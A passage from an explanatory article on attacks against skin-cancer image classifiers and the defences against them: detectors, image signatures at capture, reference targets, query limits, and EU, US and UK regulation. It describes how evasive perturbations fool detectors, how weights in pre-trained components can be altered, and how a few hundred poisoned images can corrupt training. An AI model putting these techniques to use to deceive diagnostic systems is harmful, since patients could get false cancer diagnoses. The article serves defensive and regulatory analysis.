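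*Divide and Conquer* (2025) attributes part of the damage to adding the same amount of noise everywhere. Its method adds more noise to the pixels the classifier relies on and less to the others, and it outperformed most earlier defences in the paper's tests. On a skin image, though, the pixels a good classifier relies on are mostly in the lesion, so the heaviest noise could fall on the structures that matter for diagnosis.

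Tests of diffusion purifiers on attacked skin images are hard to find. Laousy and colleagues used a diffusion model on dermoscopic images, but they used it to remove noise they had added for their certificates, and their task was outlining lesions. The nearest medical test of DiffPure mentioned in *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* used tissue images of cancer that had spread. Speed may also be a problem, because Wang, Li and Shen write that DiffPure needs a few minutes per image on an advanced server.

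### Recognising an attack inside the classifier

Detection leaves the image unchanged, so it cannot blur a lesion. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) reported in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that attacks on medical images are easy both to make and to detect. Like Finlayson and colleagues, they used ResNet-50, and they tested it on much the same three tasks. PGD with an ε of 1/255 lowered the melanoma classifier's accuracy from 87.6% to 0.4%. Attacks on everyday photographs often need an ε eight times as large.

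They suggest two reasons. Medical images have complex textures, which can make the classifier sensitive to large areas of the image. More importantly, networks designed to recognize a thousand kinds of everyday object are more complex than a two-way diagnosis requires, so the loss rises steeply around each image.

The detectors work on features, the numbers that the classifier computes from an image on the way to its diagnosis. One of them, kernel density, measures how close an image's features are to those of training images with the same diagnosis:

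KD(x) = (1/m) Σ exp(−‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here z(x) is the list of features from a late layer, the xᵢ are m training images of the class the classifier predicted, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. A training image at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at 3σ adds 0.0001. If the classifier labels an attacked melanoma image as a nevus but the image's features are far from those of real nevi, the score is low and the detector flags the image.

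Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is a score calculated at each layer from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. The other two detectors learn from examples to separate clean features from attacked ones, one using raw features and the other rounded values. The table gives each detector's AUROC on dermoscopic images, which is the chance that the detector scores an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one.

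| Detector | One-step attack | Three multi-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100% | 100% |
| Deep features | 98.7% | 99.5–99.8% |
| Rounded deep features | 86.5% | 89.3–95.5% |
| LID | 64.8% | 92.7–95.9% |

The two best detectors were almost perfect, but Ma and colleagues tested them on at most 107 dermoscopic images. They also report that a detector trained on one kind of attack recognised the others perfectly, but they used the same underlying images for training and testing in that experiment. The detector had already learned from the clean versions, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work on images from new patients.

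Ma and colleagues attribute the detectors' high scores to perturbations that affect wide areas outside the lesion. Heat maps showed that the attacks moved the classifier's focus from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image. On everyday photographs, the focus stayed on the object, and the same kinds of detector performed worse.

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, add a mathematical explanation. For a classifier with two diagnoses, the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to feature i in the last layer before the output is

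(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

where p₁ is the probability of the diagnosis that the attacker wants, and wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ are the weights linking the feature to the two diagnoses. The probability changes as the attack proceeds, but the weights do not. Each step therefore pushes a feature in the same direction, and the features end up at extreme values that clean images rarely produce.

An attacker may be able to avoid such extremes. Ma and colleagues suggested that attacks concentrated on the diseased area might fool both the classifier and the detector. *LatAtk* later described an attack that focuses on the lesion. On HAM10000 images, its perturbations, computed on a VGG16 surrogate, had a 77.1% success rate against ResNet-50, compared with 22.9% for PGD. This result does not show that the attack would evade a detector.

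### Five detectors for other cancer images

*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) compared five detectors on chest CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Two were neural networks that took the image itself as input. The other three were simpler models (logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine) that used features extracted by a network. The team trained each detector on clean images and attacked copies, then measured its accuracy on a similar mixture. The results below are for PGD with an ε of 0.004 on the 0–1 pixel scale, which is about one grey level.

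| Detector | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Random forest on deep features | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

All the detectors did worse on smaller perturbations. Joel and colleagues consider this less serious because such perturbations also change fewer diagnoses. Training a detector on smaller perturbations helped it find them, until the differences became too slight to learn.

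They also compared detection with adversarial training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On MRI, adversarial training raised the share of correct diagnoses from 50.0% to 87.9%, and detection raised it to 74.1%. On mammograms, detection did better, with 76.4% against 66.6%. Using both gave 80.0% on MRI and 70.4% on mammograms, in each case less than the better method alone. For the detection figures, the team removed flagged images and counted a removed clean image as an error but not a removed attacked image, although in a clinic that patient would still need a diagnosis.

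### When the attacker accounts for detection

Yao and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool the classifier while keeping the altered image's features close to those of normal images. They tested this on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, not skin images, changing each pixel by at most about one grey level. The table shows the share of PGD images that each detector caught when it was set to reject 10% of clean images.

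| Detector | Eye, ordinary attack | Eye, evasive attack | Chest, ordinary attack | Chest, evasive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 98.6% | 13.2% | 100% | 50.5% |
| LID | 98.6% | 35.5% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network on features | 100% | 8.2% | 100% | 0% |

The evasive attack still changed 99.5% of the eye diagnoses and 90.9% of the chest diagnoses. The detector based on Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far an image's features lie from the average, had an AUROC of 4.2% on eye images and 0% on chest images because it scored attacked images as more normal than real ones. A clinic could instead flag images that look too typical, but an attacker who knew this could make the altered images slightly less typical.

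Running several detectors together might not solve the problem. An earlier attack that targeted only kernel density reduced that detector's AUROC to 51.6% on eye images but left the neural-network detector at 95.0%. Yao and colleagues' attack lowered all the detectors' scores at once. According to *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), a longer version of the study that adds brain CT, the attacker knew the classifier's weights but not which detector was in use.

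Keeping the weights secret helped somewhat. When the attacker knew only the classifier's architecture and used a budget of four grey levels, the ordinary attack changed 83.2% of ResNet-50's eye diagnoses and the evasive attack changed 68.2%. The evasive attack still lowered the kernel density detector's AUROC from 98.7% to 78.0%.

### Why many defences only appeared to work

A defence may withstand a test because it is sound or because the attack was unsuitable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven had hidden the gradient that PGD follows, which made PGD an unsuitable test.

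A defence can hide the gradient in several ways. Rounding pixel values makes the output change in jumps, so the gradient is zero or undefined almost everywhere. A random step gives a different gradient each time, and a long chain of calculations can shrink the gradient towards zero or make it extremely large. Athalye and colleagues replaced steps such as rounding with smooth approximations when calculating the gradient, and averaged over the random choices. Of the seven defences that hid their gradients, they defeated six completely and one partly. The other two defences both used adversarial training.

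Several of the failed defences resemble those for skin images. One group of defences rounded pixel values, compressed images, or deleted random pixels and filled them in by minimising total variation. The strongest of these kept more than 60% accuracy on everyday photographs in its developers' tests, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0%. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which used a generative network to purify images, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. The detector LID missed adversarial examples that the classifier misjudged with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

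They therefore say that any evaluation must include an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The following table applies that test to the defences in this section.

| Defence | Adaptive attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiscale purifier, skin | No | Unknown |
| Purifiers built on generative models, images in general | Yes | Usually weaker than adversarial training, according to *LightPure* |
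| Ma and colleagues' four detectors, skin | No | Unknown |
| Kernel density and LID, eye and chest | Yes, by Yao and colleagues | Missed most attacks in three of four tests, and about half in the other |
| Joel and colleagues' five detectors | No | Unknown |

Wang, Li and Shen describe their main attacks as white-box, but the attacker had access only to the classifier and did not account for the purifier. This seems to have affected the results, because the one-step attack was the weakest against the classifier alone but did the most damage when the purifier was added. With a budget of six grey levels, it reduced accuracy to 46.1%, compared with 53.0% for PGD. This may be because the one-step method changes nearly every pixel by the full amount, which leaves more for the purifier to remove. An attack designed for the purifier could do at least as well as the strongest of these attacks.

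A one-step attack that beats a multi-step one is also among Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of hidden gradients. Here it is weaker evidence, because the attacker never tried to compute a gradient through the purifier. The absence of these signs is weak evidence too. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the five signs do not cover every case, and that defences which add random noise inside a network often appear strong because their gradients are hidden. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reviews how researchers test diffusion purifiers and recommends a more reliable method.

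### A hundred false alarms for five attacks

Even a detector that catches every attack may be hard to use if attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has altered five of the 10,000 images a clinic checks. A detector with 99% specificity catches all five but also wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,995 untouched images, so only about one flagged image in 21 is a real attack.

| Specificity | False alarms | Share of flagged images that are attacks |
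|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 100 | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 33% |

A detector with an AUROC close to 100% may still have a specificity below 99%. Ma and colleagues' kernel density detector separated clean and attacked skin images perfectly, but the test included at most 107 clean images, so the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a clinic would have 300 false alarms per 10,000 clean images. Images from an unfamiliar camera might raise the rate, since their features could also lie far from those of the training images.

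Staff could photograph a flagged lesion again or send it to a dermatologist, and 100 extra checks per 10,000 images might be acceptable. But after dozens of false alarms in a row, staff might start to ignore the warnings. A detector would be more useful against malicious software that alters every file, because the share of flagged images would jump from 1% to nearly 100% and staff would notice at once.

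An evasive attacker would remove most of that benefit. In Yao and colleagues' test on eye images, the kernel density detector caught 13.2% of the evasive attacks at 90% specificity. A detector that performed the same way at the clinic would raise 1,000 false alarms and catch, on average, fewer than one of the five attacks. If the software altered every file, the share of flagged images would rise only from 10% to about 13%.

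## Protecting the image from camera to classifier, and what regulators require

Adversarial training, purifiers and detectors all deal with an image that someone may already have altered. A clinic can also try to prevent the alteration by controlling each step from image capture to diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues called such measures infrastructural defences and recommended them for any medical classifier that someone has a motive to deceive, because they expected no general algorithmic fix in the short term.

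### A fingerprint made at capture

When a camera photographs a mole, its software turns the sensor's readings into a file, and digital checks can start from that moment. Finlayson and colleagues proposed that the imaging device immediately store every image's digital fingerprint, a code called a hash, computed with a function H:

h = H(file)

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit code, and changing one pixel by one grey level changes about half of the bits. Finding a different file with the same code would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer can make. Comparing hashes therefore detects a PGD perturbation of one grey level as reliably as a crude edit. Unlike the detectors, this check has no threshold to set and does not raise false alarms about unusual moles.

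The clinic computes the code again just before diagnosis and compares it with the stored one. This works only if the attacker cannot replace the stored code. Malicious software that can edit an image may also be able to hash the edited version and overwrite the original code. A digital signature closes this gap. The camera holds a secret key and uses it to sign the hash:

s = Sign(secret key, H(file))

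Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature s belongs to the file, but only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new file.

Ordinary processing also changes the code. A hospital that shrinks the image, compresses it or deletes the patient's name from the metadata will get a mismatch even though nobody has tampered with the image. It therefore has to check the original file before processing it, and do the processing on a computer it trusts. A check made when the image enters the archive will miss an edit made between the archive and the classifier.

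Because a dishonest dermatologist may control the clinic's computers, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that a third party process the raw images, so that neither the clinic nor the insurer could alter them. They compared this with the federal rules for how American laboratories handle clinical samples.

They expected such a system to be hard to introduce. In 2018, five companies supplied about half of the American market for electronic health records and hundreds supplied the rest, with no shared way to verify that a message was intact. Hospitals also update their software slowly. By one estimate, moving to a new edition of the standard disease codes cost large health centres up to $20 million each and took up to 15 years. A phone app is simpler because one developer can control both the capture screen and the classifier, but the developer loses this advantage if the app accepts pictures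 from the phone's gallery.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Like a hash, a signature cannot reveal ink on the skin or a sticker on the lens. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out this limit themselves, using the hypothetical example of an ophthalmologist who sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens so that an outside company's software finds disease in every eye.

An attacker could also edit a photograph, display it on a monitor and photograph the screen with the signing camera. This might work, because the three apps in the sticker experiment returned diagnoses for lesions shown on a monitor. Photographing the screen would probably erase a faint pixel pattern, but a lesion swapped for another would still appear in the new photograph.

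An attacker can also take several unaltered photographs, all with valid signatures, and submit only the one that favors the diagnosis they want. The camera could include a running number in the signed data, which would at least show that some photographs were missing.

### Checking the lens, the file and the user

A clinic can check for a sticker on the lens by photographing a reference target, such as a plain white card with a few printed colours, and comparing the photo with one taken when the lens was clean. A dark dot shows up better on white than on skin. The invented lens dot that darkened skin by about 13 grey levels would darken a white card with a value of 0.9 by about 20. The card also has no lesion to hide the pattern, and software can reduce noise by averaging neighbouring pixels. If noise shifts each pixel by about 3 grey levels, it shifts the average of 100 pixels by only about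 0.3.

The colour patches would also reveal a shifted colour balance, which can change a diagnosis even without an attacker. But someone can put on a sticker after staff have done the check. At home, the person holding the phone may want a false reading.

Taking a second image with another camera would expose a sticker on the first camera if the classifier's answers differed, but they often differ without an attack. At the rates found for repeat photographs in the Moleanalyzer-Pro and San Francisco studies, a clinic that photographed 10,000 lesions again would have roughly 750 to 3,000 conflicts to resolve with no attacker present. The second camera also would not expose ink, which appears in both images.

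Copying only the pixel values into a new file removes any words hidden in the metadata. Software can remove words in the picture by cropping the borders or by using text recognition to find and cover them. This would also remove many scale bars, which cause false alarms in some classifiers. Faint text over the lesion is harder to remove, because the software may not recognise it and covering it would hide part of the lesion.

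A limit on queries slows attackers who learn from a model's answers. If an online service accepted 100 images per user per day, Koga and Takemoto's search for a universal pattern, at 5 to 10 million queries, would take one user 137 to 274 years. A search for a harmful colour shift in a single photograph, at 1,020 queries, would take 11 days. An attacker with many accounts would be faster. The limit has no effect on an attack computed on a surrogate model. A developer also cannot enforce it reliably if the whole classifier runs on the user's phone, as DermoApp's does.

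The last safeguard is a clinician who has examined the patient and can compare the skin with the picture. The radiologists who judged altered mammograms could not make that kind of comparison. If the clinician recorded an opinion before reading the software's answer, a false answer would be less likely to sway it.

| Safeguard | Can expose or block | Does not expose or block |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checked just before diagnosis | Edits to the file after capture, including perturbations and added words | Ink, lens stickers, photographs of a screen, a selected photograph |
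| Reference target | Stickers and dirt on the lens, shifted colours | Ink, edits to the file |
| Second camera | A sticker on the first camera | Ink, edits to both files |
| Removal of metadata and text | Words in the metadata or the margins | Faint words over the lesion, perturbations |
| Query limit | Searches that need many answers | Surrogate attacks, ink, added words |
| Clinician who has seen the skin | Ink, swapped pictures, implausible results | A false "benign" for a melanoma that looks like a nevus |

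### Tampering with the model

All the safeguards except the clinician depend on the classifier itself being sound. Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017), in *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, showed that an attacker could corrupt the classifier before the clinic installed it. The attack targets a pre-trained component, such as ResNet-50, to which a developer adds a final part that produces the diagnosis. In a survey of GitHub projects active in 2016, 13.8% of the machine-learning projects used at least one of seven popular components of this kind.

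The attacker in the experiment wanted one particular melanoma image to be classified as benign. The team rebuilt a well-known skin-cancer screener around Inception-v3, using 708 melanomas and 1,633 nevi from the ISIC archive, and it was 80.4% accurate when not under attack. The attacker could see half of the training images but did not know how the developer would build the final part of the screener, so the attacker trained a simple stand-in for it.

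The attack then changed the component's weights instead of the image. The attacker computed how strongly each weight affected the diagnosis of the chosen image. Weights close to zero usually matter little for other images, so the attacker selected those with a large effect on the chosen image's diagnosis and changed each one slightly to push that diagnosis toward "benign". The attacker then repeated the process with the altered component.

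Over 156 trials, the success rate rose from 52% with the smallest permitted changes to 100% with the largest, even though the developer had retrained the whole system on skin images after installing the component. About 3% of the diagnoses of other images changed, partly because of ordinary variation between training runs, so a developer who tested the classifier's accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. The article's abstract gives the share of weights altered by the attack as 3.3%, but its detailed results give about 0.03%.

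The attacker needed the victim's photograph in advance, and a new photograph of the same mole might not trigger the error, so the attack is less practical against a patient who hasn't yet visited the clinic. It could still work for a fraudster who plans to submit a known image. Developers can detect tampering during distribution by comparing a component's hash with the one its publisher provides, but this doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher.

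Attackers can also poison the training images. Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies of medical AI and write in a newspaper article about the review, *Veneno digital*, that 100 to 500 manipulated images can be enough, even in a collection of millions. They conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned images, not their share, because training presents the same images to the model repeatedly. The poisoned model may fail only for a chosen group of patients and work normally for everyone else.

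The article does not single out skin images. If the finding holds for them, the size of the ISIC archive offers little protection, since 100 images would be less than 0.1% of its public dermoscopic images. Vega Barbas and colleagues propose running several models from different suppliers, plus earlier versions of the same model, and sending a case to a person when they disagree. An attacker would then have to poison most of the models. The clinic would also have to handle disagreements not caused by an attack, as it would with a second camera.

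### What the EU's AI Act asks for

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The attacks it names include data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) and adversarial examples, which it defines as inputs designed to make a model err.

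A separate paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from their surroundings. This covers unintended changes, such as a camera's unusual colour balance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction between adversarial robustness and natural robustness, the latter often concerning shifts in the kind of data a model receives.

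It is unclear whether Article 15 covers attacks by authorised users. The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but a dermatologist who perturbs images for profit, or a patient who draws on a mole, may be authorised to use the system. The later sentence on adversarial examples has no such restriction, so a court or regulator could read the duty more broadly.

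The Act applies to a skin-lesion classifier through the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU's main law on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as the MDR, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes that most AI-enabled medical devices meet both conditions and must comply with the AI Act as well as the MDR.

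### The new date, and devices already on sale

Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

Many classifiers will remain exempt after the 2028 date. If a manufacturer has sold even one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter for public hospitals. The exemption could discourage developers from redesigning old classifiers to resist attacks, because a redesign might bring those classifiers under the full requirements.

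The organisations that certify medical devices, called notified bodies, will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR procedure, so manufacturers will not need a separate assessment. Notified bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, says the Omnibus did not change this integrated procedure.

The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit duplicate requirements, including those of Article 15, where the MDR protects patients at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The MDR requires manufacturers to address information security and unauthorised access but does not mention adversarial examples, so it would be hard to argue that it covers them as well as Article 15 does.

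In a separate reform, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the arrangement again by moving the MDR to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Under the Omnibus, only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Article 15 is not among them. The German Medical Association (2026) opposes the move and wants lawmakers either to drop it or to copy the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the MDR.

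On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee supports removing duplicate requirements and wants the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices through delegated acts. The position is not law, but it means Article 15 may never apply in its present form to skin-lesion classifiers.

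### The United States and the United Kingdom

American law approaches the problem through general cybersecurity. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A company that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to market one must:

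- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide updates and patches;
- list the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

The list of components is relevant to the attack by Zhang, Ji and Wang because it could show that a classifier contains a network from an outside source. But a name and version number alone would not reveal that someone had altered the network's weights. The statute does not mention adversarial examples.

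The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software is more specific, listing data poisoning and model evasion (its term for inputs crafted to cause a wrong classification) among the threats manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance, even when final, makes recommendations that do not bind manufacturers.

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software intended for diagnosis. Their safety requirements come from EU directives of the 1990s and do not mention adversarial examples. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025, and manufacturers must report serious incidents to the regulator within 15 days at most. A melanoma missed because of an altered image might count, but the manufacturer could report it only if somebody discovered the cause.

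### Apps outside the rules, and the missing pass mark

Whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. An app that stores photographs of moles for comparison over time may not be one, but an app that offers to assess cancer risk probably is, and a disclaimer that it is "not a diagnostic tool" does not necessarily change that. Taylor Wessing notes that some medical devices in the lowest-risk class, which manufacturers certify themselves, may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The MDR generally puts software that informs a diagnosis in a higher class, so a skin-cancer app should seldom qualify for this exception.

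General-purpose models are a larger gap. A company that offers one for all kinds of tasks, rather than as a diagnostic product, can stay outside the device rules even if millions of people use it to check their moles. Article 55 of the AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable of these models, including adversarial testing, but those duties concern large-scale dangers to society rather than a wrong answer about one patient's skin.

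For devices that the rules do cover, neither Article 15 nor section 524B specifies an attack to test against, a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy under attack. Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. Nolte and colleagues (2025) found shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, and wrote their analysis partly to inform these benchmarks and the technical standards. Until such standards exist, a manufacturer and its notified body have to decide what level of robustness is "appropriate".

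A useful standard would have to specify the attack, the attacker's access, the size of the change and the pixel scale it is measured on, and the sensitivity the classifier must retain. It would also have to include more than one kind of attack. If it tested only small pixel changes, manufacturers could pass by using adversarial training while their classifiers remained vulnerable to ink or lens stickers. A test with a marked lesion, a dotted lens and a misleading label would be cheaper to run and closer to the manipulations that have misled actual products.
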